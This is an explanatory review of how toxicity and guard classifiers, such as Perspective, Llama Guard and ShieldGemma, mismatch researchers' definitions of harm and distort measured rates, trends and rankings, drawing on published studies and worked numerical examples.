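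Readers may also judge the same words differently when a machine produces them. Members of a group can use a reclaimed slur among themselves, but a language model never belongs to the group, even if it produces text saying that it does. Comment moderators also have to weigh harm against the commenter's freedom of speech, which is not a consideration for a model's output. For both reasons, a study of chatbots might reasonably use a stricter definition of harm than a study of comments.

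Some harms appear only across many outputs. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless on its own, but a model that makes nearly every doctor a man is biased. Rauh and colleagues call this a distributional harm. A classifier that scores each output separately will miss it.

### What people found when they checked the grades

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest early evidence on whether Perspective's scores could be trusted. The DeepMind team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and tried to make it less toxic. They removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data, rejected toxic outputs with a second classifier, and steered the model away from toxic wording as it generated text. By the automatic measure, the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 44%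 to 17% under the strictest data filter, and to 1% when they also filtered the outputs.

People rated 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters per text. On average, they also found the versions with lower Perspective scores less toxic, so the improvement was real. But after strong detoxification, individual flags became unreliable, and most continuations that scored above 0.75 were false positives. With the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

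As a model produces less toxic text, a larger share of the classifier's flags are wrong, even if the classifier gets no worse. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are toxic, the classifier flags 80 of them and 18 harmless answers. If detoxification leaves only 5 toxic answers, it flags 4 of them and about 20 harmless ones. A developer who pushes the score down further is mostly training the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. For this reason, Welbl and colleagues doubted that further gains on the automatic measure would mean much.

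Perspective's scores also suggested a difference between dialects that human ratings did not. Welbl and colleagues prompted the original model with tweets in African American English and in a variety closer to white speakers' English. Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of the African American English tweets and 59% of the others. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10, respectively. They rated only 100 texts per group, so they could have missed a small difference, but their ratings gave no evidence of a large one.

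Some false alarms came from the test's 20-token limit, which can cut a word in the middle. A harmless word that begins with "ass" may then look like an insult. Longer samples avoided this and tended to bring scores and human ratings closer together.

### Mismatches peculiar to guard models

Guard models avoid some of these problems because their makers built them for chatbot conversations. They are now the usual choice for judging answers. *UniGuard* (2026), for example, compares a new guard with Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, and reduces their different labels to "safe" and "unsafe" to score them all the same way. These shared labels hide differences in what "safe" means for each model.

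The meaning of a "safe" label depends first on the classifier's taxonomy. *SafePyramid* (2026) counts Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard among the guards that typically learn a fixed list of risks and are therefore limited by it. Such a guard should label a harmful answer "safe" if it fits none of the categories. Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard to do this. For some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the policy in the prompt and changed the correct label from "unsafe" to "safe". They left the text itself unchanged, so the model learned that "safe" means "breaks none of the rules listed here".

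Gaps in the taxonomy also make it hard to generalize from a tool's test results to other data. According to *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's technical paper on its guard, OpenAI's moderation endpoint had an F1 of 0.79 on OpenAI's own test data but only 0.25 on ToxicChat, which contains real chatbot prompts and defines toxicity differently. The texts also differ, so the definition isn't the only cause of the gap. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective on 491 web pages, using a definition of harm that included misinformation and illegal activities. Perspective flagged only 51% of the pages that were harmful under that definition.

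Researchers often have to relabel data before they can compare guards. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes merging nine datasets with 32,460 texts, fitting them to a shared list of 15 categories and relabelling them. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit of benchmark labels that contradicted the testing team's policy. The team changed these labels but stressed that the original benchmark was not necessarily wrong, since its makers may have assumed a different policy.

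Mismatch can also come from what the classifier judges, which may be the user's request, the model's response or the whole exchange. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that recommends stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should rate the request safe and the response unsafe. The reverse, in which a user asks for something dangerous and the chatbot refuses, is at least as common in safety tests. If a team wants to know how often a model gives harmful responses but has the classifier judge requests, it will measure the users' behaviour instead. If the classifier judges the whole exchange, the result depends on whether a harmful request with a good refusal counts as harmful.

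ShieldGemma's instructions differ in the same way. A user's message breaks the policy if it contains harmful content or is meant to get the model to generate it, whereas a response breaks the policy only if it contains such content. The user's message serves as context for judging the response. Google also tested ShieldGemma on OpenAI's data, which consists of web text rather than user messages or model responses, so the team treated each text as a response to an empty message.

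Finally, a guard detects policy violations, and a violation need not hurt anyone, as with the earlier examples of a correct answer about the dose of a medicine and a kind reply to a suicidal user that lacked a link to health resources. The guidelines aren't based on consequences either. ShieldGemma's rule on dangerous content covers instructions for building firearms whether or not they work, but a study of whether chatbots help people make weapons would need that distinction. A model can also do harm without a violation, since the one that makes nearly every doctor a man breaks no rule in any single conversation.

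### When a miss is correct

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives the most useful recent figures on what guard classifiers miss. It compared four of them on the same texts, about 200 from each of six public benchmarks. Half the texts were harmful according to the benchmarks' own labels. WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI and Aegis from Nvidia.

| Guard model | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Share of all texts flagged |
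|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 34.5% | 4.8% | about 35% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 50.2% | 3.8% | about 27% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 10.9% | 13.1% | about 51% |
| Aegis (7B) | 16.7% | 18.7% | about 51% |

The last column follows from the other two because half the texts are labeled harmful. A team that measured the share of harmful texts in this collection would report 27% with ShieldGemma and 51% with Aegis. Aegis's figure is close to the benchmarks' 50% only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with two of the benchmarks.

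ShieldGemma, which looks like the worst guard in the table, has a policy that covers only four types of harm. BeaverTails, one of the benchmarks, has 14 categories, and Hu notes that ShieldGemma missed most of the harms in it. Suppose a chatbot reveals a private person's home address in a friendly tone. BeaverTails has a category for privacy violations, so the response is harmful by its definition. ShieldGemma's policy doesn't mention privacy, so "No" is the correct answer to each question it is asked. Safety-Flag would record a miss even though ShieldGemma applied its policy correctly.

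Other misses would be errors even under the classifier's own definition of harm. One text in the collection says that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy covers the promotion of discrimination and names disability, so ShieldGemma should flag this text.

The overall miss rate doesn't distinguish harmful texts outside the classifier's policies from those it should have caught. ShieldGemma caught 49.8% of the harmful texts. Assuming it flagged none that fell outside its four policies, it caught 83% of what it was supposed to catch if those policies covered 60% of the harmful texts, but only 55% if they covered 90%. Hu released every guard's decision on every text, so someone could count each kind of miss by labelling the missed texts under ShieldGemma's policy.

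Hu accounted for differing definitions of harm in one case, leaving the collection's seventh benchmark out of the guard comparison because it asks whether everyday actions are immoral, which content-safety guards don't aim to judge. The same argument applies to individual categories within the other six benchmarks, but there the harms a guard doesn't cover still count as misses. That is the right way to count for a team whose target definition includes privacy, because the team needs to know how much harm the guard will overlook, whatever the reason. But reading 50.2% as a measure of how well Google trained the model is misleading.

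Some of the benchmark labels are doubtful too. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 25 texts from each of six benchmarks under that benchmark's own policy. The two models mostly agreed with the labels, but on Aegis's benchmark they agreed with each other much more than with the labels, so a few misses there may be labeling errors.

### Reclaimed slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited guards on text where the policy is harder to apply, using 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had judged each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the community. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, for example to express pride or friendship, and the rest were derogatory.

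The audit covered Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and four general-purpose language models. Chance and Chang measured agreement with the community's judgement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. Nearly every system scored below zero on the n-word, and WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post.

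These failures have different causes. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers text that demeans or dehumanises people for a personal characteristic. Chance and Chang argue that friendly use of a slur within a group does neither, so Llama Guard misapplies its own policy when it flags such use. ShieldGemma's policy lists racial slurs as an example of hate speech but allows positive references to a protected group, and a reclaimed slur can fit both descriptions. WildGuard's developers built it to recognise harmful requests to a chatbot. The audit gave it posts that request nothing and treated its "harmful request" label as meaning "derogatory", so its 100% false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how well it would do its intended job. Chance and Chang express the same reservation about all four tools.

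The figures for OpenAI's endpoint need particular caution because the audit says in one place that the endpoint returns only category scores and in another that it writes labels with reasons, which it is not designed to do.

Whether a guard that flags reclaimed slurs grades language models badly depends on how the study defines harm. Welbl and colleagues deliberately did not ask their raters to make exceptions for reclaimed terms, because they thought a model without an identity could not safely use them. By that standard, WildGuard would be right to flag a chatbot that greets a user with a slur, but wrong to flag the user's own message or a chatbot that quotes the message to translate it. A single safe-or-unsafe label covers all three cases, so researchers have to decide in advance which to count as harmful.

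### When one tool filters, labels and grades

Comparing the grades with another source can reveal the errors described so far, but this is harder if the same classifier helped to make the model. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues describe how developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, researchers used its scores as labels for training other systems, and both then used Perspective to grade the results.

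An early version of Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. A developer who filters training data with such a classifier deletes many harmless pages that contain similar sentences. The trained model has seen fewer of these sentences and writes fewer of them, so when the same classifier grades the model, it flags less and the grade improves. Politely worded hate scores low and passes the filter. The model can learn to write it, and this won't show in the grade because the classifier scores those answers low too.

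When Welbl and colleagues applied their strictest filter, which removed 78% of the training documents, the model became worse at predicting text of every kind. The decline was larger for text about actresses than for text about actors, and larger for tweets in African American English than for the comparison tweets. The toxicity score reflected none of these changes, and the researchers found them only because they also measured how well the model predicted text by and about different groups.

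They filtered with Perspective because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation". That choice is sensible for a developer who wants a low score, but it makes the low score weaker evidence of safety. To avoid using Perspective twice, they filtered the model's outputs with a separate classifier. However, that classifier was trained on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had labelled for toxicity. The two classifiers therefore relied on much the same definition and were likely to share some errors.

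Perspective's closure will not end this practice, because a language model with a suitable prompt can fill the same roles. Mendu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to sort three million web pages into safe, harmful, and neutral discussion of a harmful topic. They trained a smaller filter, HarmFormer, on about 250,000 of these pages and tested it on other pages labelled with the same prompt. HarmFormer's F1 for harmful content was 0.85, which measures how well it imitates the prompt. On pages labelled by human experts, the prompt itself had an F1 of 0.83, and it tended to confuse news reports about hate or violence with pages that promote them. If HarmFormer learned to make the same mistake, the test counted its answer as correct. Mendu and colleagues also tested HarmFormer on OpenAI's moderation data, which somebody else had labelled, and it still did better than Perspective and Llama Guard 3.

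## How does a mismatch distort a study's conclusions?

Researchers who count harmful texts usually want to compare the counts, for example to find out whether one forum is more hostile than another, whether abuse fell after a rule change, or which of two chatbots is safer. A classifier's mistakes sometimes affect both sides equally and cancel out. But a classifier that defines harm differently from the study often misjudges more texts on one side than on the other, which can create a false difference or hide a real one.

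### From error rates to a measured rate

The measured rate is the share of texts that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. If a share *p* of the texts is harmful under the target definition, the correct flags make up *p* times the sensitivity. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, is harmless, and the classifier wrongly flags some of it at its false positive rate. Together:

measured rate = sensitivity × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*).

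When harm is rare, the second term can easily be the larger one, because nearly all the texts are harmless.

In an invented example, two online communities have 10,000 posts each, and 5% of posts are harmful in both. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.6 in both communities, but its false positive rate is 0.02 in the first and 0.10 in the second, where friends often swear at each other.

| | Little swearing | Much swearing |
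|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 190 of 9,500 | 950 of 9,500 |
| Measured rate | 4.9% | 12.5% |
| True rate | 5% | 5% |

The second community looks two and a half times as harmful as the first, although the two are equally harmful.

The same numbers could come from one community before and after its moderators discourage swearing. Suppose people swear less but post as much real abuse as before, and the classifier still catches 60% of that abuse. The measured rate of harm falls from 12.5% to 4.9%, a drop of about 61%. The team could report that discouraging swearing prevented most of the harm, even though the amount of abuse didn't change.

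Systematic error is error that differs between the groups, periods or systems being compared. A mismatch can cause it even if the classifier applies the same criteria to every post, because the mix of harmless posts can differ. Suppose that in two communities the classifier flags half of the harmless posts that contain swearing and 1% of the other harmless posts. If about 2% of harmless posts contain swearing in the first community and 18% in the second, the false positive rates are roughly 0.02 and 0.10.

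### Why error need not make effects look smaller

Many researchers believe that classification errors can only weaken a finding, so that any effect they still detect must be real. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call this a widespread misconception. It comes from a special case in which it is true. If the sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both groups, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

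measured difference = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true difference.

For an imperfect classifier that does better than chance, the factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the measured difference is smaller than the true difference but has the same direction.

In the community with a lot of swearing, for example, the factor is 0.5. If its moderators halved the rate of harmful posts from 5% to 2.5% without reducing the swearing, the measured rate would fall only from 12.5% to 11.25%. That is a measured drop of 10%, compared with 61% for the policy that only reduced swearing.

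Once the error rates differ, the measured difference can be large even if there is no true difference. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) applies a rule that epidemiologists have used since the 1950s. A group's net error is its false alarms minus its misses, as a share of all its texts. The measured difference between two groups equals the true difference plus the difference between their net errors. In the invented example, the net errors are −0.1 and +7.5 percentage points, which accounts for the whole gap of 7.6 points. Depending on their sizes and signs, net errors can enlarge a true difference, cancel it or reverse it.

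A classifier can score well overall even if its error rate differs between the conditions a study compares. Crayton asked six language models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, varied the prompts, and used an automatic scorer to judge whether each answer made an unsupported claim. In a sample of 288 answers, the scorer's F1 was 0.916, but its false positive rate was 2.6% under one prompt and 33.3% under another. With only 48 answers per prompt, some of that difference may be chance.

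Crayton then compared prompts on 300 matched sets of answers. As measured by the automatic scorer, telling a model that it surely knew the answer produced 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than a neutral request to reconsider. When a separate language model scored the answers using written instructions, the increase was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Because the reference labels came from a model, not a person, the experiment shows how far a comparison can depend on the scorer, but not which scorer was right.

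### Two wrong findings from an accurate classifier

TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested what happens when researchers put Perspective's labels into a regression, a statistical model that relates an outcome to several variables. They used 448,000 comments from news sites in the Civil Comments dataset, which includes each comment's number of likes and human labels for toxicity and for whether the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Perspective's labels matched the human majority on 92% of the comments, with an F1 of 0.79. These conditions were favourable because Jigsaw had commissioned the human labels and the two definitions of toxicity were nearly the same.

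The team ran two regressions, each once with the human labels and once with Perspective's:

- The first predicted whether a comment disclosed an identity from its likes, its toxicity and the combination of the two. With human labels, likes had a direct relationship with disclosure. With Perspective's labels, that relationship disappeared, and a researcher might have concluded that toxicity explained it.
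- The second predicted whether a comment was toxic from its likes, identity disclosure and their combination. With Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic. With human labels, there was no detectable relationship.

The same accurate classifier therefore masked one relationship and produced a false one. Perspective was more likely to wrongly flag comments that disclosed an identity, but the correlation between its errors and disclosure was only 0.12. In a small study, random noise might have obscured an error of that size. A very large dataset greatly reduces the noise but not the bias, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

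In a regression, errors in one variable can also create a false effect for another. Suppose women in parliament receive more abuse than men, and abuse makes politicians post less, but gender has no effect of its own. A regression with a perfect measure of abuse would find no effect of gender. With a noisy measure, the regression adjusts for only part of the abuse, so part of the drop in posting caused by abuse looks like an effect of gender. This can happen even if the classifier's error rates are the same for everyone. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues simulated a classifier with 74% accuracy whose errors depended on the outcome, the estimated effect had the opposite sign to the true one.

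Few researchers seem to account for this. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used machine learning to classify text, most of them in communication journals. Researchers reported accuracy metrics such as precision or recall in 85% of the studies, but they explicitly acknowledged misclassification in only 19% and corrected for it in just one. They used the classifier's output as an explanatory variable in a statistical model in 44% of the studies, and as the outcome in 40%. The review covered all kinds of text classification, not just harm, and it predates the widespread use of language models as annotators.

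Language models have the same problem. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the strongest models they tried, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. The most common error was missing an effect, but the models' labels also produced some effects that were absent with human labels and some that had the wrong sign. Stronger models did better in the experiment, and today's models are stronger than those of 2025. However, the type of task and how close a result was to the threshold of statistical significance both predicted wrong conclusions better than the model's accuracy did.

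Making a classifier more accurate does not correct the error caused by a wrong definition. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, simulated a study of how peaceful protests affect an outcome such as votes against the government. They gave peaceful protests a small positive effect and violent protests a strong negative one. When the codebook did not mention violence, even annotators who applied it perfectly mixed the two kinds. The estimate stayed wrong however accurate the language model was. Statistical correction did not help either, because it relied on expert labels made with the same codebook.

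A toxicity score may combine texts that have opposite effects on readers. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so some toxic content apparently holds readers' attention. If hate speech drives its targets away while rude arguments keep other people reading, a study that uses toxicity to measure the effect of hate speech could find no effect, or a positive one, even if the classifier labels every comment correctly by its own definition.

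### German tweets and inflated scores

Perspective's scores for German show how systematic error can affect comparisons between countries. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) scored about 2.7 million randomly sampled tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 0.023 in the other countries.

To check whether German speakers are simply ruder on Twitter, the team also compared the same content in different languages. When they machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English, the median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Italian tweets scored about the same in English as in Italian, which suggests that the drop didn't happen just because translation software softens insults. When the team translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher than the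 English ones. Even summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are seldom rude in any language, scored higher in German than in English.

All of these medians are far below any usual threshold, but the number of flagged texts changed too. In a sample of 10,000 vaccine tweets, a threshold of 0.7 flagged about ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. Nogara and colleagues could not find the cause, but they noticed that a few exact scores made up more than 10% of all the German scores, which suggests a fault in the model. Such a fault is an inaccuracy, not a mismatch of definitions, but it distorts a comparison in the same way, by raising the false positive rate on only one side.

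Some earlier findings may therefore be partly artefacts. Hoseini and colleagues used Perspective on Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory and found that those in German and Portuguese were more toxic than those in English. The German result is now doubtful, but Nogara and colleagues did not test Portuguese. Czymara and colleagues used Perspective's identity attack score to identify ethnic insults in YouTube comments, and classified 2.7% of comments in their French data, 5.4% in their German data and 6.3% in their British data as insults. Nogara and colleagues examined only toxicity, so it remains unclear whether the German figure is too high.

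Studies that use only German text are less distorted, because toxicity scores are inflated on both sides of a comparison. If the inflation is equal, a team could still learn whether one German forum is more toxic than another, but not how toxic either forum is.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Developers who test chatbots often report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts to get a model to comply with harmful requests that succeed. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, decides which attempts succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the formula for the measured rate also applies to attack success rates, with successful attacks in place of harmful posts.

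In one example, attacks on two systems each succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each system. Yet the judge would be expected to report success rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. Those figures imply that it recognises 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. On the second, it recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30%. Its errors therefore lean towards "safe" on the first system and "harmful" on the second. A team that checked only whether the judge was equally accurate on both systems would find no problem and would wrongly report that the second was easier to attack.

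Chouldechova and colleagues also point to real cases. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's particular style of safe response as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. They also scored the same attack on two later models with two judges. With a rule-based judge, the attack's measured success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order. Either at least one judge was badly wrong about at least one model, or the two judges applied different definitions of success.

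*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it compares judges' verdicts with human labels. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack method, the harm category and the model that wrote the response. Responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge, so judging errors may distort a comparison between a small and a large model.

The choice of prompts can introduce a mismatch before the judge sees any response. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a widely cited set of 160 prompts intended to violate AI companies' policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the researchers considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline, and two plainly acceptable. A high success rate on such prompts may mean that a chatbot is unsafe, or just that it answers permitted questions.

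### When rankings and trends survive

A ranking stays correct if the true gap is larger than the difference in net error that works against it. In the invented example, the community with little swearing would need more than 18% harmful posts, against 5% in the other, before the classifier ranked it as more harmful. A mismatch of that size would outweigh most realistic differences between forums, but a smaller one would reverse the order only of forums with similar rates of harm. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), which concerns language models that judge which of two answers is better, cites research finding that judges disagree mainly about answers of similar quality. This pattern limits the damage to rankings. The paper also cites work showing that a biased judge can disturb a ranking even when its accuracy is high.

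Random errors distort conclusions less than systematic ones. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several countries, randomly changed its judge's labels at rates based on observed disagreement and repeated this 1,000 times. The model rankings stayed almost the same, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The paper acknowledges that this does not rule out systematic bias. Random changes affect every model's labels in much the same way, whereas the errors in the earlier examples fell mostly on one side.

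Getting the same ranking from several classifiers is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the judges tended to disagree with human votes on the same comparisons, and a majority vote of five judges was no better than the best single judge. Harm classifiers with related training data probably share errors too. If Perspective and Detoxify both rank one forum as worse than another, that may only confirm that the forum is worse by Jigsaw's definition.

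A finding can also hold when the classifier's errors would tend to hide it. If the community with more swearing had the *lower* measured rate, the extra false alarms could not explain the result. As long as the classifier caught at least as large a share of the harmful posts there, that community must really have a lower rate of harmful posts. A team can make this argument if it knows how the error rates compare between the communities, even if it doesn't know their exact values.

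The direction of an effect is generally more reliable than its size. In two of Crayton's three comparisons, the automatic scorer and the reference model agreed on which prompt led to more unsupported claims. One difference barely changed, from 16.3 to 16.7 percentage points, but the other shrank from 11.3 to 7.0.

Measuring a trend requires using the same version of a classifier throughout, but Jigsaw retrained its Perspective classifier without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report a test by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in HELM's toxicity benchmark. A team that scored each month's posts as they came in could have seen measured toxicity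 fall by half without any change in what people wrote. Scoring the whole collection at once avoids this.

Even a fixed classifier can produce a false trend if language changes. New slurs lower its sensitivity, and more casual swearing raises its false positive rate. Comparing the weeks just before and after an event leaves little time for such drift, but an event also changes what people write about. After a terrorist attack, more posts will contain words such as "killed" and "Muslim". Hede and colleagues found that these words raised Perspective's scores even in the neutral sentences they tested. Part of an apparent surge in hostility could therefore come from people discussing the news.

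The same doubt applies to the 23% rise in incivility that Frimer and colleagues found among members of Congress, since politicians may have begun to write more bluntly without becoming more uncivil in other ways. Törnberg and Chueri used a different method and also found growing incivility among parliamentarians, which makes a real rise in Congress more plausible but cannot confirm the 23% figure.

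## How can a team tell whether a classifier fits its definition?

Before scoring any data, a team can look for a mismatch by comparing its own definition of harm with what the classifier learned to detect. It can start with the score's name and published definition, but both can mislead. The same label name means different things in different datasets, and the people who label training data respond to features of a text that the definition does not mention.

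### Same label, different contents

*Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compares six English datasets used to train harm classifiers. Several have a hate speech category, but their definitions differ widely. In the dataset by Waseem and Hovy, a tweet is hateful if it meets any of eleven conditions, one of which is criticising a minority without a well-founded argument. Davidson and colleagues count a tweet as hate speech if it expresses hatred towards a group or aims to humiliate or insult its members. In HatEval, a set of tweets about immigrants and women, hate speech includes referring to immigrants as competitors for government resources. A calm complaint that migrants get public housing first could therefore be hate speech in HatEval but not in Davidson's data.

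Fortuna and colleagues also compared the texts by averaging the word vectors in each message, averaging the results for each category, and measuring the distances between categories. Davidson's hate speech was close to HatEval's and to the "identity hate" category in Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, but further from Waseem and Hovy's. Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets were closer to Jigsaw's toxic comments than to the misogynous tweets in another dataset. Averaged word vectors reflect topic and website as well as definition, so we can't tell from these distances how much of the difference comes from the definitions.

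Jigsaw describes obscenity, insults, threats and identity hate as types of toxicity, but in its dataset Fortuna and colleagues found 317 comments labelled obscene and 301 labelled as insults that were not labelled toxic. A classifier trained on this data will produce a toxicity score that leaves out some of what Jigsaw calls toxic.

Such differences help explain why classifiers often do badly on a new dataset even when the label name stays the same. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, review experiments in which neural networks trained on one Twitter hate speech dataset lost more than 30 points of F1, out of 100, on another. BERT models lost 2 to 30 points. These are old models, and Yin and Zubiaga also attribute the losses to unusual spellings, small and skewed datasets, and implicit hate.

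### What raters respond to

In *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models*, Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2025) investigated which features of a comment lead people to label it as harmful. They were interested in three popular classifiers: Perspective for toxicity, a model by Davidson and colleagues for offensive language, and a model by Aluru and colleagues for hate speech. They studied a dataset that imitates the labelled comments such classifiers learn from, and did not test the classifiers themselves.

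The dataset has 3,481 comments on political news from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, all from August 2021. Five American crowdworkers judged each comment against three definitions:

- A hateful comment expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or its author means to humiliate or insult the group's members.
- An offensive comment is hurtful, derogatory or obscene.
- A toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make readers want to leave.

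A comment received a label if at least three of the five workers applied it. The researchers then coded 909 of the comments for other features, such as target, aggressive tone, sarcasm, and whether the comment contained an insult, accusation or threat. Their main analysis covers the 823 comments directed at a group, an individual or somebody's behaviour.

| Labels by majority vote | Directed comments |
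|---|---|
| None | 449 |
| Hateful only | 21 |
| Offensive only | 59 |
| Toxic only | 50 |
| Hateful and offensive | 13 |
| Hateful and toxic | 15 |
| Offensive and toxic | 117 |
| All three | 99 |

Of the 374 comments with any label, 244 had at least two. Only 21 of the 148 hateful comments were neither offensive nor toxic. The overlap was similar in the full dataset, where 622 of the 803 toxic comments were also offensive (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023, *"HOT" ChatGPT*).

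Most of the tests described earlier could not separate a classifier's inaccuracy from a mismatch in definitions. Here the same people labelled the same texts under three definitions, so their labels show how well a perfect toxicity classifier would find hateful comments. A classifier that always matched the majority's toxic label would flag 281 of the 823 comments, and 114 of those flagged are hateful. Its sensitivity for hateful comments would be 77%, its false positive rate 25%, and its F1 only 0.53. For offensive comments, its F1 would be 0.76. No improvement to the toxicity classifier could raise these figures. However, some of the apparent mismatch is noise in the workers' judgements.

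Insults and name-calling made all three labels more likely. The codebook counts derision as name-calling if it uses a particular term for someone and as an insult if it doesn't. The definitions of offensive and toxic mention neither, and Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that raters may look for both whenever a question is about harm, whatever the definition says.

Other features distinguished the labels somewhat:

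- Hateful comments were more likely to contain accusations or threats.
- Offensive comments tended to be aggressive, and those with only the offensive label were less often sarcastic.
- Toxic comments were more often sarcastic or threatening. Those with only the toxic label were less likely to be openly aggressive.

"Threat" here covers any suggestion that physical harm to someone would be desirable. In one comment coded as a threat, the commenter was glad that a man had "caught it" and hoped he would think again about sending children to school without masks.

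The researchers expected comments aimed at groups to be labelled hateful more often, since the definition of hateful requires a targeted group. They report that the data confirmed this, but the evidence is weak. Their category combined comments aimed at groups with comments aimed at individuals, and its link with the hateful label was significant only at the 10% level. The same category predicted the toxic label more clearly, although the definition of toxic includes nothing about targets.

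A group may fit the classifier's definition but fall outside the study's. One comment labeled only as hateful joked about a plan to get anti-vaxxers bitten by vipers. The label is reasonable because anti-vaxxers are a targeted group, but a team studying hatred based on race, religion or another protected characteristic would have to count the comment as a false positive.

### How much depends on the raters

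For each comment, Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues calculated how often each of its five raters applied a label across all the comments that rater judged, then averaged the five rates. This average had the largest coefficient in the analysis of each of the three labels. For example, a comment was more likely to be labeled toxic if it happened to go to raters who often called comments toxic.

The size of the coefficient exaggerates how much the raters matter relative to the text. The average can range from 0, if the raters never use the label, to 1, if they always do, but few real groups of raters differ by nearly that much. Each rater's rate also includes their judgement of the comment in question. With 608 workers, a typical rater judged only about 29 comments, so one judgement somewhat affects the rate. The direction of the effect is still believable, given how widely the annotators of the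 British election tweets differed.

Raters' own experience also affects what they label as toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. If a study defines harm from the point of view of the people attacked, the team needs to know whether such people labelled the training data. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw did not document the demographics of Perspective's raters, so a team using Perspective cannot find out.

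Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the data with what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose raters call 20% of comments toxic. Two labels picked at random from the whole dataset then differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If two raters of the same comment differ 16% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. These raters agree on 84% of comments, but they would agree on 68% by chance.

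Alpha was below 0.5 for all three labels. Social scientists conventionally want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Agreement was highest for offensive comments, then hateful, then toxic. We would expect this order if more concrete definitions are easier to apply, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may be due to chance.

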